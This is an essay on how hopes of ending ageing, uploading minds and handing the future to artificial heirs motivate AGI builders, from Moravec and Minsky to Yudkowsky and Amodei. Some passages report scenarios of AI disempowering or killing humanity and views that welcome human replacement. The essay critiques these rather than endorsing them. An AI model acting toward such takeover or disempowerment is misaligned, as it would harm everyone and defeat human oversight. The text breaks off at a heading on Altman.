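# Longevity, mind uploading and succession as motivations for building artificial general intelligence

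## The three hopes and the terms used for them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Companies and governments pursue both for reasons such as profit and military strength, but some of the people who build or promote advanced AI also hope that it will end ageing, let human minds move into computers, or give humanity artificial heirs. These ideas are older than the present AI industry. The roboticist Hans Moravec was writing about uploaded minds and machine descendants in the 1980s.

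One person can voice more than one of these hopes. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and reward), speculates in the University of Alberta's *Unexpected insights from an AI rock star* about people who need not die because they have a digital backup. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that people could choose to see AIs as their offspring. AI has a different role in each hope. It would do the research that cures ageing, make uploading possible, or be humanity's successor.

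### Ageing, with AI as the researcher

Radical life extension means lengthening human life far beyond today's maximum by slowing or reversing ageing. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, describes in detail how AI might achieve this. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and writes instead of "powerful AI", by which he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. Such a system would be a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human staff, and invents new methods, whereas today's critics picture AI only analysing existing data. Experiments would still have to wait for cells and animals to grow, so Amodei doubts that even this system could fit a century of biology into one year. He guesses that it could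 achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, and that the results could include a human lifespan of about 150 years.

A lifespan of 150 might lead to a much longer one. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year, so that people stop getting closer to death as they age. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey set out the arithmetic in *Escape Velocity* (2004). At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying within the year rises by about 10% with each year of age. If that rise is *g* and medicine lowers death rates at every age by *r* a year, a person's own risk changes by roughly *g* − *r* a year. If *r* equals *g*, a person faces about the same risk at 81 as at 80. If *r* stays above *g*, remaining life expectancy grows with time.

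De Grey reasoned that therapies could extend life in stages, without any single cure being sufficient. A first generation that added 30% to healthy life would give recipients another 20 years, in which a second generation could arrive, and so on. The weak point is that medical progress must stay fast for as long as people want to live, because a large gain without further advances only postpones death. People who hold this hope see a tireless artificial researcher as most important for sustaining that progress. Amodei also uses the phrase "escape velocity", but adds that there is no guarantee biology will allow it.

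### Uploading, with AI as the tool

Mind uploading means moving or copying a particular person's mind into a computer. The usual proposed route is whole brain emulation. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes this as scanning one brain's structure in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way when run on suitable hardware. Engineers would not necessarily have to understand how the brain produces thought, since they would be copying it. An earlier roadmap, *Whole brain emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), connects the technique with backup copies and "digital immortality".

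A scan of a whole brain would yield far more data than people could work through by hand, and *How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps* expects automation and AI to do most of the work of turning that data into a model. Some believers in powerful AI still think uploading is the more distant hope. Amodei calls it almost certainly possible in principle but likely to fall outside the first 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives.

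The phrase "moving or copying" obscures the possibility that an emulation could behave exactly like someone even if that person had not survived. Sutton asks whether a person restored from a backup would be the same person or a new one, and points out that a backup that can be restored once can be restored a thousand times.

### Succession and the two kinds of heir

Succession means artificial minds taking over from humans as the main bearers of civilisation, whether or not humans go extinct. A successionist thinks this would be good, or at least acceptable. Journalists sometimes use "successionist" more narrowly. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel reserves it for people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it wrong to hold the machines back or even to give them human values.

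The heir could be an AI that engineers build from scratch, with no person's memories or character in it. It could also be a human changed by technology, through enhancement of the body and brain or through uploading. Writers often call such a being posthuman, meaning that it descends from humans or was once human, and has capacities far beyond theirs. Sutton's forecast covers both kinds of heir, since he told Patel that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. Émile Torres, a critic of both ideas, insists on the difference between them in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), but argues that either heir would probably push ordinary humans out.

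People who want one kind of heir may reject the other. At a New York symposium on AI as a "worthy successor", Samuel met transhumanists, who hope to keep some version of humanity going through longer lives, sharper minds and eventually uploading. She also met a researcher from a major AI company who thought it would be all right if no humans survived, because the AIs had been trained on human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. Uploading belongs to both the second hope and the third, because it is a way for the uploaded person to go on living and would also be a succession if uploads came to run the world.

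Some people expect humans and AI to merge, which would make the choice between heirs unnecessary. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), thinks this will not happen by default. People have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops, and a real merger with AI would mean rewiring so much of the brain that it might no longer be the same person's. Alexander also notes that for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. The chess case is good evidence that merged humans would not stay competitive with AI for long. It is a weaker objection for someone who wants to merge or upload to stay alive and does not mind being less capable than AI.

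### What has to go right

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The three hopes relate to alignment and existential risk in quite different ways.

AI can extend people's lives only if it leaves them alive and helps them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. All the extra years in his calculations come from cases in which the launch succeeds. The statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, considers the prospects for radical life extension excellent if superintelligence is aligned. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), likewise bases the hope of managing rapid change on AI "that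 we trust not to kill us" and that works on people's behalf. Timing also matters, because a cure can't help someone who has already died.

Uploading needs all of this, and an uploaded mind would also depend on whoever controlled its hardware for as long as it ran. They could copy it, alter it or switch it off. Amodei writes that uploads might help humanity transcend its physical limits, but that they also carry risks he finds "disquieting".

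Some forms of succession, by contrast, do not require human survival, and others leave people alive but powerless. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could become powerless without any AI seizing power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because these systems could not run without human workers, taxpayers and audiences. Once machines fill those roles better, institutions lose that reason to look after people, and anyone who resists the change loses ground to those who accept it. They count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. A successionist could consider the same outcome, with AI in charge and humans living quietly on the side, a success.

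Successionists would not welcome every succession. Alexander tells two stories in which AI inherits the future. In one, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, make art, argue about philosophy and remember their human forebears fondly, while ordinary humans stay on Earth or die out. In the other, a machine with no consciousness kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Whether successionists get the worthy heir they hope for therefore depends heavily on how developers build AI, while a person who hopes only for a longer life can judge the result by whether they live longer.

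### Motive, justification and forecast

A motive is someone's reason for building AI. A justification is the argument they offer for building it, and a forecast is what they expect to happen. People discussing AI and immortality often fail to distinguish the three.

Mara, an invented engineer, joins an AI company because the problems are absorbing and the pay is good. When her brother asks how she can work on something so dangerous, she answers that AI will cure the diseases of old age. She believes this argument is sound, but she privately expects AI to be running most of the economy long before it cures anything, and she does not look forward to that. Although she told her brother no lies, he would wrongly conclude from her answer that she is motivated by the hope of a longer life and expects to see it soon.

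Real people also forecast outcomes they do not prefer. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a conversation in San Francisco with a man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories. He expected the permanent disempowerment of humanity under a hopefully benevolent AI but said it was "not my preferred outcome", so his forecast alone does not make him a successionist.

The argument Sutton gave Patel has four steps: no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will eventually gain resources and power. These are all predictions, and a person can accept all four and still be horrified. Patel accepted them but still wanted to steer the outcome. Sutton also suggested that people might be proud of their AI offspring, which is a value judgement that does not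 follow from the four steps. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, describes the dispute over AI as protector or successor as one about both forecasts and evaluations.

According to *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), thinking about AI progress and its dangers is painful, and ideas that present humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable will spread because they relieve that pain. If so, a builder might adopt successionism years after starting the work it appears to explain. The mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't show whether the ideas are true, since a person could adopt a correct belief for comfort.

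### People alive now and people who might live later

Much of the disagreement over these hopes is about whose good counts. According to the person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, here meaning people now alive. According to the impersonal view, good counts equally no matter who enjoys it, including beings who do not yet exist.

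A single choice shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that 8 billion people are alive and that developers could launch a superintelligence this year. There is a 20% chance that it kills everyone and an 80% chance that it gives everyone centuries of healthy life. Waiting fifty years would cut the danger to 1%, but by then 5 billion of the 8 billion would have died in the ordinary way. If humanity comes through, another 1,000 billion people will live in the ages that follow. (All these numbers are invented.)

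On the person-affecting view, launching now is better. It gives an expected 6.4 billion living people a vastly longer life, against about 3 billion if the world waits, and the ordinary decades that the others would live out by waiting do not make up the difference. On the impersonal view, waiting is better, because future people far outnumber the living. Launching now leaves an expected 800 billion future people and waiting leaves 990 billion, a gap of 190 billion, or more than twenty times the number now alive. But if the world waits, most of the people making the choice would die without the longer life.

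Bostrom summarises his 2003 work as showing that even very long delays can be impersonally best if they lower existential risk. His 2026 paper adopts the person-affecting perspective and often favours moving fast. The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Häggström found the 2026 paper's single-minded focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom.

The choice of view also affects which hopes can justify building artificial general intelligence. Longer life and uploading offer something to people who already exist. Artificial heirs mostly do not exist yet, so an argument that their happiness could make up for the loss of humanity has to rest on the impersonal view. It also has to assume that the heirs would have moral status, meaning that they would matter morally for their own sake. If they lacked it, they would add nothing to the total, however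 many there were, and humanity's replacement would be an almost complete loss on the impersonal view.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on these hopes, but each gives an incomplete picture of what motivates people. Essays, interviews and posts record what builders and promoters have said publicly, but these statements are often justifications and sometimes advertisements. Surveys can show how common a hope is among researchers or the public, though few people who say they want a longer life have to act on that answer. Laboratory experiments test whether anyone could slow ageing or copy a brain, but a hope can motivate someone for decades without being feasible. Philosophical arguments concern whether a copy would be the same person or an heir worth having, and formal models are used to calculate how much danger a longer life would justify. Both address what would be reasonable,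 which may have little to do with what a particular engineer finds persuasive. Critics who look for the influence of these hopes on the industry usually have to infer motives from outside. Even builders' own accounts may be incomplete, since people can have several reasons for their work and may not know which would be enough to keep them doing it.

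## What early AI researchers and futurists wrote

The ideas that machines might succeed humans and that minds might outlive their bodies are both older than the computer. In *Darwin among the Machines* (1863), the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would replace humans as the ruling form of life, and urged people to destroy them while they still could. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal imagined people giving up their worn-out bodies and living on as brains in mechanical housings, perhaps wired together into shared minds. From the 1980s, a few researchers and futurists added dates and engineering details.

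### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University wrote about both uploading and succession in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected a computer as powerful as the human brain to cost about $1,000 by around 2030. To estimate the brain's computing power, he started with the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it fairly well and robot-vision programs did comparable work. He estimated that matching the retina would take roughly a billion calculations a second. He judged the whole brain to be about 10,000 times as big a job, which gave 10 trillion calculations a second. The price of computing had fallen exponentially for most of the century, and he extended that trend to get his date.

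Cheap hardware would still need the right programs to think. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec expected researchers to find these programs by adding abilities to robots a few at a time, much as evolution had added them to animals. Many colleagues disagreed. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, thought the field lacked ideas more than computing power.

The essayist Gwern, in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), calls Moravec's price forecast remarkably accurate but asks whether the retina is still the right starting point. Moravec estimated the computing needed to run a mind, but training modern AI takes enormous amounts of computing and data. Language models also learned to write and reason before robots had mastered ordinary physical work, the reverse of the order Moravec expected.

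Moravec's dates for human-level machines changed more than his hardware curve did. According to the publisher's summary of *Mind Children* (1988), he expected them within forty years, or by 2028. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he thought robots would surpass people in about fifty years. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he forecast that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, on computers ten times as powerful as his first estimate of what a brain requires. The milestones differ slightly, but his date seems to have moved about two decades later in eleven years.

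The best-known passage in *Mind Children* describes an imagined operation. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who stays awake throughout. It scans a thin outer layer of the brain with microscopic instruments and writes a program that simulates the layer's behavior. The patient presses a button to switch from the living tissue to the simulation, and releases it to switch back. Once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. At the end the skull is empty, the old body dies, and a computer running the patient's mind goes into a new body the patient has chosen.

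Because the procedure works layer by layer, the patient never reaches a moment that feels like dying. Moravec also believed that a person is a pattern rather than a particular piece of matter, so he counted the result as survival. He was describing a thought experiment, since no instrument could scan or simulate living tissue this way.

The book also describes a future that doesn't require anyone to survive. Moravec argued that human culture had already begun to evolve outside the genes, in libraries and computers, and still needed people only to keep it going. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he wrote, culture can pass from machine to machine and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He compared the machines of his day to newborns who need constant parental care, and denied that humanity would face oblivion if it were "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

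Mind uploading and machine heirs both address Moravec's complaint that, although genes usually survive in a person's relatives, "too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us". An upload would preserve those aspects in one person, and machine heirs would preserve some of them in a culture. But Moravec also thought that any mind hoping for immortality would have to keep adapting from within. After enough adaptation, an upload might have little more in common with the original person than a machine heir would.

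*Robot* (1999) added a timetable and a fuller account of what would happen to people. Moravec described four generations of general-purpose robots, with roughly the intelligence of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human, arriving about a decade apart between 2010 and 2040. He endorsed the succession he predicted. He called the robots humanity's offspring in a more powerful form, and thought that people should give them every advantage and bow out when humans had nothing more to contribute.

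Moravec had discussed some of these ideas in about 1993 with the artist Dike Blair, whose *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* covers an earlier book project. He proposed lowering the retirement age step by step until it reached birth, with taxes on robot-run companies paying for everyone's pension. "The trick is to handle this retirement gracefully," he told Blair. The plan requires people to keep taxing industries that no longer need them, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect humans to lose that kind of leverage. Moravec conceded that the plan would require international rules and some "human collusion". In the more distant future, he pictured an expanding cyberspace that consumes the material world and preserves what it meets, including living things, as simulations that might never notice the change.

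Most of this is forecast, although *Mind Children* ends by recommending that people deliberately steer evolution towards minds with greater foresight. Moravec comes closest to giving a motive in the interview with Blair. At about ten, he read a science fiction novel in which a giant computer oversees a contest of intellect, and the idea of building an intelligent machine "really caught my fancy". He also remembered being disappointed as a child to find that he wasn't a robot. By this account, his fascination with thinking machines came decades before his arguments about pensions and descendants.

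### Minsky's argument from long life to machine children

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combined the hopes for longevity, mind uploading and succession in a single argument in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994). He began with medicine's failure to raise the maximum human lifespan. Average lifespan had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, but the maximum was still about 115. He doubted that curing diseases one at a time would change this. He argued that cells make random errors in too many ways for any simple mechanism to correct, and that the body holds no master plan from which to rebuild its larger structures.

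Minsky foresaw replacement as the remedy. Surgeons could already replace some organs, and he expected them to manage the rest eventually, but a transplanted brain would bring someone else's knowledge and identity with it. Engineers would therefore have to copy the person's own brain. Minsky thought they could leave out most of the detail, because a brain could hardly work if each part depended on everything happening inside the others. A copy would need to reproduce only the functions of each part that have important effects on other parts. He admitted that a trillion components were too many to build one by one, but calculated that a million construction machines, each making a thousand parts a second, would finish in minutes.

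Minsky also wanted better brains, because he thought people who lived longer would reach the limits of the ones they had. He relied on a review of memory experiments by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who found that people never learned and retained more than about two bits a second for long. Someone who kept up that rate for twelve hours a day over a century would gather about 3 billion bits, less than a compact disc could hold. Minsky thought a replacement brain could store far more and might run a million times faster, so that half a minute would feel like a year.

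Minsky wrote that by this stage people would be "making ourselves into machines", and that it would make little sense to ask whether machines would replace them. He adopted Moravec's phrase "mind-children" and answered his title question with "Yes, but they will be our children."

Minsky's case for replacing worn-out brains does not directly support creating new minds. If engineers replaced a person's brain piece by piece, that person might live longer, but a person who designed a mind from scratch would still die. Minsky also conceded that existing ethical systems had no good answer to how many new minds there should be or who should choose their characters.

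While preparing the essay, Minsky informally polled several audiences about its ideas. At least three quarters of the people seemed to think that human life was already too long, and they worried about boredom and outliving their friends. His scientist friends, however, said they had enough problems to solve to fill many centuries. These responses are weak evidence about either group, but they suggest that Minsky did not regard his enthusiasm as typical. The essay is mainly a forecast, which it justifies at the end by arguing that humanity should ensure that the long work of evolution does not go to waste. Minsky gives no sign that he took up AI in order to live longer.

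### Kurzweil and living until the technology arrives

By the 1990s many futurists tied such forecasts to a single event, the Singularity. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the term. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted the imminent creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence and compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. He argued that people living beforehand could not expect to predict what smarter minds would do afterwards.

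The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that technological progress is exponential because each advance supplies tools that speed up the next. He called this the "law of accelerating returns." In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity to occur in 2045.

Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, which explains why he also gave practical advice on living longer. In *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), he and the physician Terry Grossman advised readers to cross three "bridges". The first was diet, exercise, supplements and existing medicine, which would keep them alive until biotechnology could slow ageing. Biotechnology, the second, would keep them alive until the third, when AI and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could rebuild or replace the body. The plan resembles de Grey's escape velocity, published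 in the same year, but Kurzweil's last stage depends on AI.

Kurzweil followed his own advice and reported taking some 250 supplements a day. This is better evidence of a motive than a prediction would be, because he spent money and effort on it, and it shows that he badly wanted to reach the third bridge. It is weaker evidence about why he worked on AI, since he had built a reading machine for blind people in the 1970s, long before he wrote about the bridges. In his books he mostly makes forecasts, but he also argues throughout that the technology will be worth its dangers because it will end disease and death.

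In Wired (2000), the computer scientist Bill Joy recalled getting part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* from Kurzweil. Kurzweil described people gaining "near immortality by becoming one with robotic technology", and Joy felt sure that he was understating the dangers. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson shared much of Kurzweil's ethical outlook and was ready to "salute our new overlords" if machines with wit and originality made humans obsolete. But he rejected Kurzweil's forecast. Kurzweil saw the exponential growth of transistor counts repeated almost everywhere, including in the resolution of brain scans, and Aaronson did not share this optimism.

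### The extropians

Kurzweil wrote for a mass readership, while the extropians were a much smaller circle who argued with one another, first in the journal *Extropy* and then on an email list. The philosopher Max More and the law student Tom Bell started the journal in 1988. The group took its name from "extropy", meant as the opposite of entropy or decay. Their interests included life extension, uploading, AI and cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope that later technology can revive them). Bostrom and Sandberg took part in the email list's discussions.

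Extropians stated their motives more openly than most AI researchers did. In published lists of principles, they said they wanted to live indefinitely and become more than human. Not everything they wrote was hopeful. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an economic forecast published in *Extropy*, Robin Hanson reasoned that if anyone can copy a skilled worker's mind cheaply, competition among the copies will push wages down towards the cost of running them.

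The circle's political outlook also bears on how fast its members wanted AI to arrive. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who joined as a teenager, traced his ideas to transhumanism and extropianism and noted the "explicit antiauthoritarianism" of both. People with that background tended to see proposals to slow a technology as attacks on it.

### Yudkowsky's case for haste

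Yudkowsky is now among the best-known people warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, but at first he wanted to build it as soon as possible. In an email announcing his new web pages, Yudkowsky (1996), then 17, gave the "Interim Meaning of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

Two years later, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the extropians how he had come to this view. He recalled wanting to be uploaded, to walk through his favourite fictional worlds, to build his own planet and to explore the galaxy with "effective immortality". Then he read Vinge and decided within moments how he would spend his life. At first he was sure that superintelligent beings would be ethical, and took this to mean that he would survive and join them. By 1998 he still expected them to be ethical but accepted that they might take humanity apart for its atoms.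 He wrote that his commitment hardly depended on the odds, and asked whether it would be so horrible "if humanity dies giving birth to something greater". The wish to live forever first attracted him to the idea, but it cannot have been his only reason for staying committed to it.

In *The Singularitarian Principles* he gave a different account of his motives. About 150,000 people die every day, and he wanted to end death and every other kind of suffering. "That's how I got into this in the first place," he wrote. Both accounts may be sincere, but he wrote them only two years apart, and they show how easily someone can reorder the reasons for a decision already made.

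In the same document, Yudkowsky argued for moving quickly because someone would sooner or later create either a superintelligence or a weapon that destroys humanity. Delay would not change those options, he argued, and many people then alive would die of old age during the wait. He mentioned that all four of his grandparents were alive and that he would like them to stay that way. He thought bans would also make matters worse by driving the work into secret programmes run by rogue states or terrorists.

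The daily deaths favour haste only if delay would improve safety too little to justify them, the trade-off in Bostrom's 2003 paper. Yudkowsky's urgency came at least as much from a forecast about weapons as from deaths from old age. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he named nanotechnology as the invention most likely to wipe out the human race. He wanted a self-improving AI to arrive first, and set a target of 2010, preferably 2005.

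He also considered the worst case, in which any superintelligence would be certain to exterminate humanity. Even then, he thought creating one might be a goal worth sharing, because dying to make something better seemed less pointless to him than dying of old age. He much preferred endless life and growth for everyone, but he was willing to accept succession as the second-best outcome.

### Why he changed his mind

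In 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of essays on his past mistakes. In one of them, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he reconstructs an argument he had made in 1997. He argued that if life has no meaning, all outcomes are worth zero, so that possibility doesn't affect what one should do, and one should act as though life has a meaning. People had not been able to work out what that meaning is, so they needed a superintelligence to do it. If the superintelligence then wiped out humanity, either this was the right thing to do or there was no right thing, and nobody would have grounds for complaint.

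He later saw several faults in this argument. He had treated value as a substance that outcomes contain in some absolute amount. He had assumed that a conclusion that any mind would have to accept would match what humans mean by "right", and without that assumption a superintelligence has no particular reason to be kind. He had also never defined "meaning" or "intelligence" precisely enough to notice the gap, because the argument seemed to make it safe to ignore the question of meaning.

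Eliezer Yudkowsky once felt obliged to go ahead with the best ideas available because so many lives were at stake and dangerous weapons were coming. He came to object to this haste because the number of people dying has no effect on how hard it is to build a safe superintelligence, and an inadequate design will fail however good the reasons for hurrying. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he dates his full recognition of the danger to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and realised what they would have done.

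Another of the essays, *Raised in Technophilia*, suggests why this took so long. Yudkowsky grew up with a clear sense that the opponents of technology were the bad side. His father used to say that under present rules the government would have outlawed automobiles to protect the saddle industry, and Yudkowsky had used the same example in the *Principles* when arguing against bans.

The 2008 essays are recollections, and Yudkowsky warned that he did not trust his memory of the old argument and found his early writings too painful to reread. Documents from the time support much of the story, including his early confidence that superintelligence would be ethical, though they also show that he had begun to qualify that confidence by 2001. He kept the hope of a longer life but changed his mind about how to get there and how fast. His website marks his writing from 2002 and earlier as obsolete,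 but it also carries a later essay in which he asks why life should stop being good at some critical age.

### The people who left no record

These texts all come from people who chose to write about the distant future, often for a popular audience. Most AI researchers of the period published on subjects such as vision, planning and speech, and wrote nothing about immortality or artificial heirs. Their silence is hard to interpret, because some may have found the ideas absurd, some may never have thought about them, and others may have kept quiet to protect their reputations or funding. Critics who find a religious longing for salvation in early AI draw mostly on the same few authors.

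Fame can also make these writers look more representative than they were. Gwern believes that hardly anyone accepted Moravec's forecasts until the past few years. Yudkowsky's teenage posts are easy to find because the extropians archived their email list, and people read them because he later became prominent. A researcher who held the same hopes in private would have left nothing to quote. Moravec has been publicly silent for almost two decades, and his books cannot show whether he would still want humanity to bow out.

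## What AI company leaders say about ageing and uploading

Since 2010, when Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, some of the people promising longer lives have run AI companies. They have left a fuller record than the AI researchers of the 1980s did, but their statements need careful reading. They are also raising money, hiring staff and trying to keep public support, and a promise to cure disease helps with all three, whether or not the speaker believes it.

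### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks how much faster a field would move if it had far more intelligence to draw on. He borrows his reasoning from economists, who ask similar questions about labour and land. An air force that is short of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Several things besides intelligence limit progress in biology. Clean data are scarce, the body's chemistry is so complex that researchers struggle to change one part predictably, and experiments take time. Laws and people's habits cause further delay once a treatment is ready for patients. Amodei accepts that a project such as curing cancer may take some minimum time, however much intelligence is applied to it.

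Amodei still expects a large gain because he thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. His main example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists had known about the natural version, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes in general. The same few people often make these discoveries, sometimes on small budgets, so he concludes that talent is the scarce resource. His estimate of a century of progress in a decade or less assumes that powerful AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He is even open to a thousand years of progress in that time, since millions of AI copies could work on separate problems at once, although some experiments can't begin until earlier ones have finished.

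Clinical trials are an obstacle, but Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect their small effects. Regulators approved the COVID mRNA vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months. His argument is weakest for ageing, which takes decades. If a drug against ageing took ten years to discover and ten more to test, making discovery ten times as fast would cut the total only from 20 years to 11. To shorten the testing, Amodei hopes for reliable biomarkers, measurements that quickly show whether someone is ageing more slowly. These would have to track ageing even in people taking the drug, since a drug could improve the measurement without slowing ageing.

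His figure of 150 years comes from extending a trend. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, so he considers another doubling in a compressed 21st century to be "on trend". But the earlier rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, as he acknowledges. If half of a population dies at 5 and the other half at 75, life expectancy is 40. If the children also live to 75, life expectancy rises to 75, though the maximum age stays the same. Another doubling would require a typical person to live longer than anyone on record.

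In a footnote, Amodei defends the extrapolation by arguing that smooth trends in complicated things always combine the effects of very different causes. He also points to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and to turtles that live for 200 years. These examples suggest that a much longer life is biologically possible, but they are little evidence of how soon people could have one. In another footnote, he concedes that researchers might double the human lifespan within those five to ten years without being able to tell.

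Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, for a 2025 profile, that his father died in 2006 of an illness that became far more treatable within a few years. The loss was part of why he moved from theoretical physics to biology, and he later came to think that biology was too complicated for human researchers to master without AI. This account is better evidence that he wants to cure disease than that he wants to live for centuries, although the essay includes both hopes.

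### Uploading and the dangers of rapid biology

Amodei deliberately says less about uploading. He explains in the 2024 essay that people take predictions less seriously when they come with "sci-fi" trappings, and gives uploaded minds as an example. He also dislikes hearing company leaders talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. He gives uploading only a short paragraph, outside his main forecasts. A leader who thinks talk of uploading puts people off has a reason to avoid the subject even if he cares about it, so his public silence is poor evidence that he doesn't care.

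*The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, is mainly about risks. Amodei describes humanity as entering a "rite of passage" that will test it as a species. Late in the essay, he includes longer lives among the problems that could follow even if people avoid the worst dangers. A century of medical progress in a few years might greatly extend life and let people raise their intelligence or radically alter their bodies. Amodei hopes this would be good but worries that efforts to make people smarter could also make them unstable or power-seeking. In the same passage, he mentions uploads and finds some of their risks disquieting, but does not specify which.

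In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took Amodei's warning about instability to be about longer lives, and called it more like science fiction than anything prominent AI worriers had said. He argued that writers make characters suffer for unnatural gifts partly to reassure readers about growing old and dying, and that the alternative to longer life is a death rate of 100%. He misread the example, since Amodei was writing about raising intelligence. But Mowshowitz is far more worried than Amodei about AI killing everyone and still defends longer life, so wanting it does not commit a person to building AI quickly.

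### The promise in public and to investors

Amodei has repeated the medical forecast to several audiences, with varying caution. At Davos in January 2025 he said that a doubled lifespan was "not at all crazy" and might take five to ten years with AI, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Hilariously Claims AI Will Double Human Lifespans Within a Decade* quotes his caveats that he was guessing and that people would have to "get this AI stuff right". He mentioned doubled lifespans again on the US television programme *60 Minutes*. In a September 2026 essay he again expected cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic CEO预言：癌症、心脏病等或在10年内成为历史* (2026).

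In a November 2026 video for investors, ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past", and he thought this would take less than a decade. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) compared this with his 2024 essay, in which the timeline began only once powerful AI existed and the goals differed by disease. In that essay he hoped to cut cancer by 95% or more and to prevent Alzheimer's, though he thought existing damage might be very hard to reverse. For heart disease he promised better treatment.

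The two forecasts are consistent if powerful AI has arrived or is about to, and Amodei wrote in 2024 that it could come as early as 2026. The video is still much less guarded than an essay in which he warned that everything he was saying could easily be wrong. In *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*, Ramesh (2026) reported doubts that such predictions are realistic.

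In the video, Amodei also connects the cures to Anthropic's commercial position. In the clip that Reece (2026) transcribed in *Disease relics*, he says that the company that "gets the risks right" will have society's trust and a "license to operate", and so will be able to deliver the benefits. Reece, a software developer, found this the most compelling justification for Anthropic's approach he had seen, but feared that too much gloom would make users distrust every AI company. In 2024 Amodei had written that talking up AI's benefits could look like propaganda and that too much "talking your book" was bad for the soul, but by 2026 he was making the medical promise to people deciding whether to buy Anthropic's shares.

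None of this shows that Amodei is insincere. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, observed that the January essay also works as marketing, but did not accuse Amodei of bad faith. Torres (2026), in *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap*, called the talk of cures a marketing strategy that hides a wish to replace humanity with posthumans. Torres relies on a passage of *Machines of Loving Grace* about "biological freedom", in which people gain full control over their weight, appearance and reproduction. Torres compares this with the extropians' "morphological freedom", the right to transform one's own body.

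The resemblance is real, and Amodei clearly wants medicine to do more than repair people. But he published that passage, the 150-year lifespan and his view of uploading under his own name, so he doesn't seem to be hiding them. Wanting people to be able to change their bodies is also different from wanting everyone to become posthuman. Torres has stronger evidence for a narrower point, that Amodei wants to move quickly. In another recent video that Torres quotes, Amodei says he doesn't know whether the cures will take five, ten or fifteen years, but "we're going to try to do it as fast as we can". He says this even though he also warns that the technology is dangerous.

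### Altman on merging, and where he has put his money

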